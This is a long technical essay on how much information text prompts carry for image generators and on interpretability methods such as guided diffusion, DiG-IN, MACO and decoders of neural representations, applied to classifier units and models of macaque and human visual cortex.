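Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages*, use the same inequality to ask when describing something takes longer than specifying it directly. They write about users' intentions. A user has an output Y in mind, such as a picture, and would accept any output in some set T. The user writes a description U, from which a model generates Ŷ. This gives

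I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; U) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ H(Y)

where H(Y), the entropy, is the average number of bits it takes to identify Y exactly.

Their central quantity is the task specificity σ, the smallest value of I(Y; Ŷ) at which the result is acceptable with probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε. If all outputs are equally likely, σ is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of possible outputs to acceptable ones. It is zero if the user would accept any output and H(Y) if the user would accept only the exact output.

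The translation gap Δ is the cost of using a general-purpose language for a particular domain. An efficient code gives short codes to common things and long codes to rare ones, and everyday language reflects what people often talk about. Most bananas in pictures are yellow, but people seldom write "yellow banana" because the colour goes without saying. A code based on language therefore spends too many bits on a very common sight. Formally,

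Δ = D_KL(p_M ‖ p_NL)

where p_M is the distribution of outputs in the domain and p_NL is the distribution that natural language implies. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that result from using a code designed for the wrong distribution.

Wagner and colleagues then give a lower bound on the length of a description:

L_NL(σ) ≥ σ + Δ

A formal language, such as a list of pixel values, always specifies the output in full. Its average length is H(Y) + R, where R is its redundancy. Setting the two lengths equal gives the crossover

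σ* = H(Y) + R − Δ

With invented values of 100 bits for H(Y), 10 for R and 30 for Δ, the crossover is at 80 bits. Words can be shorter than direct specification only for tasks below that specificity, and even then the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem accounts only for length, not for the effort of learning a formal language. It also assumes that the first attempt succeeds and that natural language contains no redundancy. Both assumptions favour natural language. The crossover lies below H(Y) only if R is smaller than Δ, and for most domains Wagner and colleagues support this by intuition rather than proof.

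The bound itself also has a problem when the user would accept any output. In that case σ is zero and an empty prompt is enough, but the bound still requires Δ bits. Those are the extra bits needed to describe a complete output, and the argument doesn't justify adding all of them to a partial description. The theorem is more convincing for nearly complete specifications than for the loose ones in most prompts, and the formula probably doesn't give the exact crossover point.

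As evidence, Wagner and colleagues cite a study of people using the image generator Midjourney. Over repeated attempts, users wrote longer prompts and added terms such as "4k" and "trending", which improve the results regardless of their ordinary meaning. This fits the idea that stricter requirements take more effort to put into words, but it doesn't show that any user reached a point where drawing the picture would have been easier.

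Extending the framework to features makes the acceptable set all images with a(x) ≥ t, for some chosen activation t. The researcher can measure a(x), so it is easier to check whether an image belongs to this set than whether it matches a user's wishes. But the researcher doesn't know in advance what kinds of images belong to the set, whereas users usually have some idea of what they want.

The details a prompt omits also matter more when the image is meant to activate a feature than when it is meant for a person. Generators learn from pictures that people took and captions that people wrote, so they often fill in missing details the way people would want. Someone who asks for a dog sled probably wants snow, but any effect the snow has on a feature's activation is accidental. A prompt can safely omit a property only if changing that property barely changes a(x).

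### Counting the bits

The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x accepts 77 tokens, including one that marks the start of the text and one that marks the end. The remaining 75 come from a vocabulary of 49,408, so a prompt can contain at most

75 × log₂ 49,408 ≈ 1,170 bits

Nearly all of these possible prompts are gibberish. English carries about one bit of information per letter, according to a common estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon's experiments in the 1950s. Seventy-five tokens of ordinary English, or perhaps 300 letters, therefore contain only about 300 bits.

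The starting noise is much larger. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, it consists of four numbers at each of 64 by 64 positions, or 16,384 numbers. Strictly speaking, they contain no more information than the seed from which the computer calculates them, which is 64 bits for a 64-bit seed. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that someone with limited computing power who doesn't know the seed can't distinguish the output of a strong pseudorandom generator from true randomness. In practice, the noise acts like 16,384 independent random numbers, and the prompt doesn't affect any of them.

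Newer generators accept longer prompts. Imagen 4.0, the generator used in the macaque study, accepts up to 480 tokens. With a vocabulary the size of CLIP's, a prompt of that length would hold about 7,500 bits.

Even this is tiny compared with a complete image. Wagner and colleagues calculate that there are 2^1,500,000 possible colour pictures of only 250 by 250 pixels. Each character from a 32-character alphabet provides five bits, so a text would need 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel, to single out any one of these pictures. They acknowledge that the pictures people want are a much smaller set.

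Activating a feature rarely requires a particular picture, though. One photograph in 20 lies above the 95th natural-image percentile, so reaching that level takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information. The 99th percentile takes 6.6 bits. Ranking among the 15 most activating of 1.2 million photographs takes 16.3 bits, a small fraction of what a sentence contains.

Raw capacity therefore seldom limits a prompt. The figure of 6.6 bits is for picking one picture from a numbered set of 100, but language doesn't number pictures. The few bits that a feature needs may concern distinctions that words don't draw or that the generator ignores. Specifying the preferred angle of a V1 neuron to the nearest ten degrees means choosing among 36 directions, which takes 5.2 bits. A prompt can include "rotated by 40 degrees", but Imagen can't reliably draw the angle, so most of the 5.2 bits are lost between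 the prompt and the image. For a texture without a name, the loss comes earlier, when someone chooses the words. Soft prompts can avoid this earlier loss.

### The information that selection adds

A researcher can estimate how much a prompt leaves out by counting how many of its images reach the chosen activation t. Let p be the probability that an image from a random seed does so:

p = P(a(x) ≥ t | prompt)

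If the researcher keeps only the images that reach t, each of these becomes 1/p times as likely as before, and all others become impossible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one is then exactly log₂(1/p). Any other way of changing the distribution so that every image reaches t would require at least as large a divergence. The selection still needed after the prompt is therefore

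−log₂ P(a(x) ≥ t | prompt)

If one image in eight reaches t, this comes to three bits, the number it takes to point to one image in eight.

The following illustration uses invented prompts, assumes that activations follow a normal distribution and sets t to 6.

| Prompt | Mean activation | Standard deviation | Images per success | Selection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 261 | 8.0 bits |
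| B | 4 | 1.5 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| C | 2 | 3 | 11 | 3.5 bits |

Prompt B needs about 24 times fewer images than prompt A, or about 4.6 fewer bits of selection. Prompt C has the same low average activation as A, but its images vary more, so high activations are as common as with B. A vague prompt can therefore do as well as a more accurate one if the researcher keeps only the best images. Strong classifier-free guidance makes images more alike, so it could make a prompt like C do no better than A.

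The numbers of images are averages. With prompt A, generating 261 images gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance requires about 780.

Repeating the calculation for images generated without a prompt shows how much each prompt contributes. If 1% of unprompted images reach 6, reaching it takes 6.6 bits in total. Prompt B supplies about 3.2 of those bits, and selection supplies the rest. Prompt A makes success less likely than using no prompt.

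Selection adds information about the feature because the choice depends on a(x). Suppose a researcher generates 100 images from the prompt "water" and picks the one that most activates each of two neurons. For one neuron this is image 17, which shows ripples, and for the other it is image 62, which shows foam. Both neurons were tested on the same images, so the difference between the two choices must come from the activations. Choosing one of n images can add at most log₂ n bits, or about 6.6 bits for 100 images.

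The macaque study relied on this kind of selection. Lad and colleagues kept the best of 15 images for each neuron, which adds at most 3.9 bits. If the alignment search amounted to trying 36 rotations of each image, each neuron had 540 candidates, and choosing among them could add as much as 9.1 bits, more than the 6.6 needed to reach the 99th percentile. The real contribution must have been smaller, because rotated copies of an image are similar and the same search raised almost no random photographs above that percentile. Even so, the success rates reflect both the words and the selection.

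To separate the two, a researcher can report the share of all images that reach t before any selection. Small samples give little information about rare successes. If none of 15 images reaches t, the true success rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence, so the researcher can conclude only that the prompt leaves at least 2.5 bits to selection. Fitting a normal curve to the 15 values isn't a safe substitute for generating more images, because many features are inactive on most images and very active on a few.

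This measures only what a prompt leaves out about reaching t. Like the scores for generated images, it can't show when a description is too narrow.

### What happens when a description replaces an image

Selection can make up for missing words, but only if the generator sometimes produces the right image. It therefore helps to know how much of an image survives when a model describes it and a generator redraws it from the description. In *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2025) tried to measure this. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to generate one image from each of 150 prompts in ImageRewardDB, a public collection. They then gave each image to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that accepts images, with the instruction "Describe the Image", and used the original generator to make a new image from each description.

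The researchers compared each pair of images with three measures. LPIPS is the distance between the two images in the internal layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and is meant to match human judgements of similarity. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure at matching positions, and identical images score 1. Colour distance compares the mean and spread of the red, green and blue values. For each measure, they set a threshold beyond which they counted an image as degraded.

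| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Counted as degraded | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.635 | 0.054 | Above 0.5 | 99.3% |
| SSIM | 0.355 | 0.115 | Below 0.5 | 91.5% |
| Colour distance | 30.17 | 18.84 | Above 44 | 19.9% |

The last two percentages are impossible with 150 pairs, since 137 pairs would be 91.3% and 138 would be 92.0%. All three are possible with 141 pairs, so some pairs may be missing from the analysis.

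A larger problem is that Kodathala and Vunnam attribute the differences to the description without comparing two images generated from the same original prompt. Such images would also differ in layout, pose and background, and both LPIPS and SSIM are sensitive to layout, so many pairs might count as degraded even without a description in between. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is large, because recovering the starting noise, without changing the prompt, brought their new images much closer to the originals.

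The experiment therefore can't separate what is lost in captioning from what is lost in generation, or either of them from ordinary variation between seeds. In one example, the original prompt asked for a "fantasy creature" with white fur, "drooping rabbity ears" and small fangs. The description calls the creature a white rabbit and spends several sentences on a glowing forest with colourful mushrooms, none of which the prompt mentions. The language model may have mistaken an invented creature for a rabbit, or the generator may have drawn a rabbit.

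More comparisons could separate the sources of loss. Generating several images from the original prompt would show how much images vary with the seed alone. Comparing the description with the first image would show what the captioning lost, and comparing the new image with the description would show what the generator got wrong. Studying a feature would also require measuring a(x) for every image, because similarity scores predict it poorly.

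The experiment supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a prompt alone isn't enough to reproduce an image. One description had more than 300 words, compared with nine in the original prompt, but the redrawn image still differed from the first.

### Why images can show more than the text they came from

Some evidence seems to contradict the data-processing inequality. In the similarity analysis by Lad and colleagues, a language model's embeddings of the written descriptions reproduced the similarities between V4 neurons with a correlation of 0.36. Embeddings of images generated from these descriptions, computed with the image encoder DINOv3, reached 0.43. In V1, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.34. Lad and colleagues conclude that generating images partly reverses the loss from putting the neurons' preferences into words.

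The inequality limits the information that is present, however, and these correlations measure how much of it a particular method can find. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this distinction precise. They define the usable information that X provides about Y as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here V is the set of prediction methods that an observer can use, H_V(Y) is the lowest average error (measured as negative log-likelihood) that these methods achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. The difference between the two is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible method, and the data-processing inequality then holds, but if V is limited, computation can increase usable information.

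Xu and colleagues give encryption as an example. An encrypted message contains the same information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it, but it is almost useless to an ordinary reader. Decrypting it adds no information in Shannon's sense but makes the existing information usable. Finzi and colleagues similarly argue that it seems paradoxical for computation to create information only if we assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

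A generator similarly makes explicit what a description implies. The phrase "a glossy, dark spherical form with a bright specular highlight" implies a certain pattern of light and dark, but a text embedding may not represent that pattern in a way that a simple correlation can detect. The generator has learned from millions of pictures what such a form looks like, so it can draw the pattern. Anyone with the text and the generator could obtain everything the images contain, so the images can't contain more information about the neuron than the text did.

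The comparison also uses different encoders for images and text. DINOv3 may be better suited to visual neurons than the language model that embedded the text. In V4, DINOv3 embeddings of the original photographs reached a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.36 for text embeddings of the captions. A stronger text encoder might capture more of the structure in the descriptions without any images.

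The generator may also help by adding likely details that the description leaves out. If a description mentions an eye, the generator will usually add skin or fur around it. Neurons that respond to eyes may also respond to these surroundings, because the two appear together in natural scenes. The added details can therefore make the images match a typical eye neuron better than the description alone does. But if two eye neurons have the same description, these details can't recover the differences between them, and the researcher has to go back to the activations.

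## Generating images from the activation instead of from words

When a description omits part of what a feature responds to, a researcher can guide the generator with the gradient of the activation a(x) instead of a prompt. The gradient pushes the image towards a higher activation while the generator keeps it realistic. The result no longer depends on how the feature is worded, but the generative prior still shapes every image. Following the gradient can also reveal flaws in the target model that a written prompt would rarely expose.

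### Sampling and maximizing

Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces image x when nothing steers it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to study a feature through the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(b · a(x)) / Z

where b sets how strongly the feature counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With b = 0, the generator behaves as usual. The formula follows from a simple requirement. Of all distributions whose average activation reaches some level m, q is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, so it changes the generator's normal output as little as possible. A higher m corresponds to a higher b.

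Suppose a generator produces three kinds of image. An ordinary kind makes up 90% of its output and doesn't activate the feature, an uncommon kind makes up 9% and activates it at 2, and a rare kind makes up 1% and activates it at 4. At b = 1, the three weights are 0.90, 0.09 · e² ≈ 0.665 and 0.01 · e⁴ ≈ 0.546, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities.

| Kind of image | Activation | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
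|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 42.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Uncommon | 2 | 9% | 31.5% | 2.2% |
| Rare | 4 | 1% | 25.9% | 97.8% |
| Average activation | | 0.22 | 1.66 | 3.95 |

Activation maximization would return the rare kind straight away, even if it made up only a billionth of the output. Sampling at b = 1 also shows that the feature responds to the rare kind. As b increases, sampling becomes more like maximizing.

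Adding the prior to the maximization doesn't make the two equivalent. Searching for the single image that maximizes log p(x) + b · a(x) returns the ordinary kind at b = 1, even though that kind doesn't activate the feature at all. Above b ≈ 1.13 the search returns the rare kind, and it doesn't return the uncommon kind at any value of b. With real images, the most probable single image can also look unlike nearly all the others. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, although nobody will ever see that sequence.

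Zhou and colleagues also compare q with the simpler method of keeping only images above a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 2 leaves 90% uncommon and 10% rare images, with an average activation of 2.2 and a divergence from p of 3.3 bits. q reaches the same average with a divergence of only 2.2 bits. Most images that pass the threshold barely do so, whereas 39% of the images drawn from q are rare ones. They prove that, at the same average activation, q's divergence is never larger than the threshold method's, and they treat closeness to natural images as a measure of how interpretable the result is. A drawback is that 29% of the images drawn from q in this example are ordinary ones that leave the feature inactive, so a researcher who samples this way still has to measure a(x) for every image.

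The argument also applies to prompts, including soft prompts, since a prompt defines a distribution of images. If a prompt's images reach the same average activation as q, their divergence from p exceeds that of q by at least the divergence between the prompt's distribution and q. A prompt can therefore do as well as q only if it produces the same distribution. The argument doesn't establish the size of the gap, which could be negligible for a feature that an ordinary phrase describes well.

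### One guided step

Nobody can compute Z or list all images, so the sampler has to approach q by guidance. The gradient of log q(x) is the gradient of log p(x) plus b times the gradient of a(x). A diffusion model already supplies an estimate of the gradient for p, because its noise estimate ε̂ is roughly −√(1 − αₜ) times the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy latent zₜ. Guidance adds the missing part:

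ε̃ = ε̂ − b · √(1 − αₜ) · ∇a(D(ẑ₀))

Here D is the decoder, ẑ₀ is the estimate of the finished latent from the first line of the DDIM step, and the gradient is with respect to zₜ. At each step, the sampler estimates the noise and then the finished latent, decodes that latent and runs the target model on the resulting image. It then computes the gradient of the activation, uses it to correct the noise estimate and continues as usual. The prompt can be empty.

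The guess ẑ₀ matters because the target model was usually trained only on clear images. Earlier forms of guidance needed a classifier trained on noisy images. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* that, for a model of a monkey's neurons, this would mean recording from monkeys while they look at noisy images.

It also makes the method approximate. The exact correction would average exp(b · a(x)) over all the finished pictures that zₜ could still turn into, then take the gradient of the logarithm of that average. The sampler instead uses the activation of one guess. Early on, when zₜ could become either a cat's face or a car, the guess is a blur of the possibilities and its activation may mean little. Implementations also scale the gradient differently. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues, for example, give it a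 fixed length, so their guidance weight doesn't mean exactly what b means in the formula for q.

The idea is older than its use with diffusion models. Plug and Play Generative Networks, the successor to the generator of Nguyen and colleagues, applied it to the code y from which a generator G makes an image. Each update adds three terms to y:

ε₁ · (R(y) − y) + ε₂ · ∇a(G(y)) + noise

R is a network trained to remove noise from codes, so R(y) − y points towards more realistic codes. The middle term raises the activation, and the random noise turns the search into approximate sampling. A researcher could replace the target model without retraining the generator, which explains the name.

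### Guidance with models of the visual cortex

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues guided a diffusion model with digital twins of V4 neurons in macaques. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet photographs without captions, so the method used no text. They used two designs of twin, one built on a network already trained to classify images and one trained only on the neural recordings. For 90 neurons whose responses both designs predicted well, they generated images with five copies of one design. They then measured how strongly five other copies of the same design, and copies of the other design, responded to those images.

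The table gives the average predicted responses and, for comparison, those for images optimised pixel by pixel. Both methods used the best of three seeds.

| Twin used to generate | Twin used to measure | Pixel optimisation | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a classifier | Same design | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Built on a classifier | Other design | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Trained on recordings only | Same design | 7.59 | 10.56 |
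| Trained on recordings only | Other design | 4.42 | 5.50 |

All the differences except the one in the top row are statistically significant. The rows that switch designs are the most informative, because an image that exploits a quirk of one twin probably won't work on a different one. In those rows, the guided images beat pixel optimisation by 19% and 24%. The lower values there don't directly measure exploitation, since the two designs may predict different-sized responses to the same image.

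Guided diffusion also took 46 seconds per image, compared with 219 for pixel optimisation. The guidance weight controls how natural the result looks. At the lowest of four weights, the images looked most like photographs and activated the neurons about as strongly as the best ImageNet photograph. Higher weights raised the predicted response until it levelled off or fell. At the high weight used for one design, 3 of the 90 images were unsatisfactory. All the responses are predictions, as in the study by Lad and colleagues, and Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did not show the images to monkeys.

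*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (Luo, Wehbe and colleagues, 2023) applies guidance to whole regions of the human brain. The method, BrainDiVE, uses functional MRI recordings of people who each looked at about 10,000 photographs. For each person, the researchers trained a linear layer to predict the activity of every voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) from CLIP's summary of the photograph. The feature is the average predicted activity of a chosen set of voxels, and its gradient guides Stable Diffusion, which is given an empty prompt.

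To test the method, Luo and colleagues chose regions with known preferences and generated 1,000 images for each. They used another CLIP model to sort the images into five categories. The table shows how often the category matched the region's preference among the 100 photographs with the highest measured activity and the 100 generated images with the highest predicted activity.

| Preference of the region | Person 1, photographs | Person 1, generated | Person 2, photographs | Person 2, generated |
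|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 40% | 61% | 45% | 68% |
| Places | 68% | 97% | 79% | 100% |
| Bodies | 49% | 75% | 60% | 69% |
| Words | 30% | 60% | 49% | 62% |
| Food | 78% | 92% | 85% | 95% |

The method clearly finds the right category without using text, but the generated images may not represent the regions better than photographs do. The photographs show everyday scenes, and a picture of someone eating can be classified as a face, a body or food, but only as one of them. A generated image that contains only a face is easier to classify. In addition, one CLIP model predicts the brain activity and another evaluates the result, and both were trained on the same collection of web images.

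BrainDiVE is more useful where researchers don't already know the answer. Two neighbouring regions, the fusiform face area and the occipital face area, both respond to faces. Luo and colleagues asked people which region's images contained more abstract shapes or lines. For person 1's photographs, the answers were almost evenly split, with 24% favouring the occipital area and 21% the fusiform area. For the generated images, the figures were 80% and 6%. Guidance may have isolated a real preference that is hard to see in crowded photographs, or it may have exaggerated a small difference in the model that predicts the activity. Only new recordings can show which differences are real. Guidance also doesn't always widen the gap. When people were asked about animals, their answers favoured the occipital area by 65% to 17% for person 5's photographs, but by only 52% to 21% for the generated images.

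Later papers keep this core but change other parts of the method. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) puts a more accurate model of the brain into BrainDiVE and generates 200 images for each group of regions. The five best images match preferences that neuroscientists had already reported, which supports the method but reveals no new preference. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (2025) uses recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a later stage of visual processing. Its guidance uses mutual information and targets groups of variables that summarise many neurons. The method starts from a given picture, such as a face or a car, and changes it more as the guidance gets stronger.

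### Guidance on sparse-autoencoder features

Zhou and colleagues compared guided diffusion directly with DiffExplainer, the soft-prompt method of Pennisi and colleagues, and with MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues that optimises only the phases of an image. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one layer of DINOv3, picked 100 of its strongly active features at random, and made images for each feature with all three methods. They tuned each method to reach roughly the activation of the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most, so that no method could win just by activating the feature more strongly. The average activations were 16.20 for guided diffusion, 15.34 for DiffExplainer and 16.51 for MACO.

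Four people then saw four images per feature without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear the shared element was on a scale from 1 to 4. Guided diffusion scored 2.92, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92. Two AI models gave similar ratings, and the descriptions for guided diffusion agreed with each other slightly more than those for the other two methods.

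So guided images look clearer than the alternatives at about the same activation, which supports the claim that soft prompts can't reach some features well. However, the raters didn't have to predict how the feature would respond, so their ratings don't show whether four images share an obvious theme because the feature responds to that theme or because the generator tends to complete a vague shape in the same familiar way.

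In this case, guidance is slower and needs more memory than pixel optimisation. This is compatible with the different timings for V4 neurons, because the time and memory needed depend on the sizes of the generator and the target model and on the number of steps.

### How DiG-IN searches the generator's inputs

DiG-IN, the method of Augustin and colleagues, changes what goes into the generator and leaves the sampling steps alone. With DDIM as the sampler, the finished image is a fixed function of these inputs. The search maximises

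a(D(z₀(z_T, C₁ … C_T, ∅₁ … ∅_T)))

where z_T is the starting noise, Cₜ is the text embedding at step t and ∅ₜ is the embedding of the empty prompt that classifier-free guidance uses at that step. Normally, C and ∅ stay the same throughout. DiG-IN gives every step its own copy and adjusts all of them together with the noise.

In each round, the generator runs all 25 denoising steps, the decoder produces the picture, the target model computes the activation, and the gradient passes back through the whole process to the inputs. Storing every intermediate value would take too much memory, so the program keeps some and recalculates the rest when needed. The search stops after 15 rounds.

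This gradient is exact, whereas guidance relies on a guess at the finished picture. But DiG-IN has to generate the image 15 times, while guidance generates it once. DiG-IN also adjusts about three million embedding values (77 vectors of 768 numbers per embedding, with two embeddings at each of 25 steps) and the 16,384 numbers of the starting noise, which no written prompt could set.

Words still influence the result, because the search starts from a prompt that names an object. Each round changes the inputs only a little, so after 15 rounds the search is still close to that prompt. These small changes are enough to turn generic water into the kind that activates a particular "water" neuron more strongly. But if a polysemantic neuron responds to cats and cars, a search that starts from "a photograph of a cat" will probably never reach a car. DiG-IN also maximizes activation, and its objective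 for a single neuron has no penalty for improbable images, so only the generator and the short search keep the images realistic.

The same method produced the edits that added sand around a fiddler crab and removed it again, which Augustin and colleagues call neuron counterfactuals. The program first finds starting noise and empty-prompt embeddings that reproduce the photograph. It then maximises

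a(x) − w₁ · ‖S · (z − z′)‖² − w₂ · ‖S · (x − x′)‖²

where x′ is the photograph and z′ its latent, x and z are the edited versions, and S is a mask that equals 1 on the animal and 0 elsewhere. The penalties protect the animal and leave the background free to change. Reversing the sign of a(x) lowers the activation instead.

The full test covers eight neurons that Salient ImageNet labels as spurious or core. The table shows how much of each neuron's heatmap lay outside the animal.

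| Class | Spurious neuron | Core neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Prairie chicken | 82% | 44% |
| Fiddler crab | 86% | 50% |
| Great white shark | 77% | |
| American alligator | 83% | |
| Koala | | 33% |
| Leonberger dog | | 31% |

The two groups don't overlap, which agrees with the human labels. The test covered eight neurons, and images were removed by hand if the animal had vanished or filled the frame, so it is closer to a demonstration than to a measurement of accuracy. The heatmap alone could have located the activation in the background, but the edit also lets the viewer identify what is there by watching sand or dry grass appear.

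Augustin and colleagues also compared their edits with a "feature attack", which changes the pixels directly. The attack reached higher activations, but its images contained mostly artificial patterns and were a worse guide to what the neuron does in ordinary photographs. The attack also usually lowered the classifier's confidence in the class that the neuron supports, so it must have changed the activations of other neurons too.

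Researchers can also run such a search on features of the diffusion model itself, as *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) does.

### Decoders that take a representation as input

Guidance and DiG-IN both use a generator that knows nothing about the target model. One can instead train a generator to accept the target model's activations where a text-to-image model accepts a text embedding. If f(x) is the vector of activations in one layer, training minimises

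‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, f(x))‖²

over many images. Florian Bordes and colleagues used this approach in 2021 to study image encoders trained without labels. To see what an encoder has kept from a photograph, a researcher feeds f(x) to the decoder and generates several images with different seeds. Properties that stay the same across the images are probably present in f(x). Properties that change, such as the background or the direction a dog faces, are either missing from f(x) or present in a form that the decoder hasn't learned to use.

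This shows what a whole layer represents. To study a single feature, the researcher has to change the vector. In 2024, Gytis Daujotas trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and used an unCLIP-type decoder, which generates images from such embeddings. Each unit has a direction d that it contributes when the autoencoder reconstructs an embedding. Adding a multiple of d to a photograph's embedding and decoding the result gives a new picture, and the difference from the original suggests what the unit means.

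Once the decoder exists, the method needs no gradient, so trying many features and strengths takes little compute. It also avoids choosing words. But the edited vector f(x) + k · d may not be the embedding of any possible image. The decoder will still produce a picture, which may just resemble common images from its training. One can check by running the new picture through the encoder to see whether the unit's activation has risen by the expected amount. It also helps to check the other units, because if twenty of them have changed, it is hard to tell what any one of them contributed to the picture.

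A decoder of this kind only works with the layer it was trained on. Guidance can do a similar job for any layer by rewarding images whose activations match those of a photograph. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did this with the predicted responses of all 1,244 V4 neurons in their data. When they tested the images on the other design of twin, the guided ones matched the target responses better than pixel-optimised ones for 98% of the photographs. In a survey, 45 people judged the guided images more like the original 82% of the time. Some of the resemblance must come from the generator, because the responses of 1,244 neurons contain far less information than a picture.

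### What the prior adds

Fel and colleagues object that a learned generator obscures what the target model contributes, and this applies to guided images too. If a feature responds to sleds, the generator will add snow whether or not the feature responds to snow.

The formula for q gives a partial answer. Because q(x)/p(x) is proportional to exp(b · a(x)), the feature's influence is in the change from the generator's normal output. In the example with three kinds of image, the ordinary kind is still the most common at b = 1, with 42.6% of the total, so a viewer who saw only the guided images might conclude that it activates the feature most. Comparing them with unguided images shows that the ordinary kind has fallen from 90%, while the rare kind has become about 26 times as common. This comparison removes whatever the generator does regardless of the feature, but it can't remove the snow,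 because snow also becomes more common when guidance adds sleds.

Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, doesn't use a learned generator. It contains no model of what a sled looks like, so it can't add snow just because sleds and snow often appear together. They compared it with the older technique from *Feature Visualization* on the class outputs of three networks. For a vision transformer, six other classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 84% of MACO's images and in 25% to 62% of the older method's. The images therefore show something that classifiers in general use, not just the one under study.

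MACO still has a weak prior, because every image must contain the average mixture of coarse and fine detail found in photographs. It therefore can't produce a plain blue surface or a single set of regular stripes, even for a feature that responds best to one of them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the frequencies of natural photographs. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to visualise groups of neurons that contribute to a prediction. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) also works without a generative model, but on predictions of human brain activity.

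Images generated from the activation are less clear. In blind ratings by Zhou and colleagues, MACO's images scored a point below guided ones on a four-point scale. Zhou and colleagues argue that natural images are the right reference for a model trained on natural images, but they accept that a natural-image prior may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the model relies on. The two approaches therefore fail in opposite ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a good result from either alone.

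An added text objective can also introduce a prior. Zhou and colleagues generated four images for one feature, varying how much they rewarded a match with a fixed prompt. The match rose from 4 to 41 on their scale and the content changed completely, but the activation stayed almost the same, between 16.1 and 17.7. All four images activate the feature strongly, so we can't tell from the activation alone which one represents it best.

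### When an image exploits the target model

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can cause a classifier to mislabel it with high confidence. Any search that follows the gradient of a(x) may find such changes. In that case, the resulting activation reflects a flaw in the model that doesn't affect ordinary photographs.

A diffusion model makes this harder because it tends to remove such patterns. As a second safeguard, Augustin and colleagues cut 16 random crops from the generated image, add noise to each and average the gradient over all of them, so that the search gains little from a pattern that works only at one exact position. Fel and colleagues measured the effect of similar safeguards on MACO for class outputs. Removing the random crops and the noise more than doubled the class output, from 5.05 to 11.7, and made the images less like photographs. Much of the activation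 from an unrestricted search therefore probably comes from patterns that don't survive small changes.

For the same reason, an image that activates a feature more strongly than any real photograph is a warning sign. Augustin and colleagues generated such images for several neurons and present this as an advantage. The images may show a purer form of what the neuron detects, without the clutter of a photograph. But the feature has never taken such values on real data, and the rest of the network may process them differently from ordinary values. A digital twin adds another risk, because its predictions of very strong responses are based on little data.

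A developer can also make visualizations misleading on purpose. In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed how to build circuits into a network that make its feature visualizations show arbitrary patterns, while its behaviour on ordinary photographs stays practically the same. The circuits distinguish optimised images from photographs and replace a unit's normal response when the image is optimised.

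More natural images should be harder to recognise in this way, but this is only a partial defence because networks can also learn to detect the output of diffusion models. A better check is to compare activations in the layers before the feature. If a guided image and a photograph both activate the feature strongly but produce very different activations in earlier layers, the feature's two responses may have different causes. Nobody has a motive to plant such a circuit in most published networks, but the concern becomes serious if someone uses the images to audit a model whose developer wants to hide something.

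### Whether the images help people

These images are meant to let a person predict how a feature will respond to something new. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested this by showing participants images that strongly activate a unit, then asking which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images as examples and 92% with real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

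Roland Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by showing two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered. Participants had to decide which copy would activate the unit more, so they needed to know which part of the photograph mattered. Optimised images helped participants understand the unit no better than simple alternatives such as photographs.

Fel and colleagues repeated this design with 174 participants and units from the output layers of three networks. People who saw MACO's images did significantly better than those who saw images from the older method, which was no better than showing no examples at all. The vision transformer was harder to predict than the two convolutional networks. These results answer part of the criticism, but no group saw real photographs, so the study can't show whether MACO does better than those. Output units also stand for named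 classes, so someone who recognises a shark in the image can guess what else activates the unit, which they couldn't do for an internal feature.

These experiments used images made without a diffusion model. Images guided by one are much easier to recognise and might improve the results, as the higher ratings in the study by Zhou and colleagues suggest. However, clarity ratings are a poor substitute for a prediction test, because a clear picture of the wrong thing makes people confident in a wrong answer.

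Real photographs are also hard to interpret because they contain many things at once. A guided image can suggest that only one of these matters, and an edited photograph can show what happens to the activation when that thing is removed. It makes sense to show people both real and generated images, and to test whether they predict the activation better with the generated images than without them.

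### Checks before drawing a conclusion

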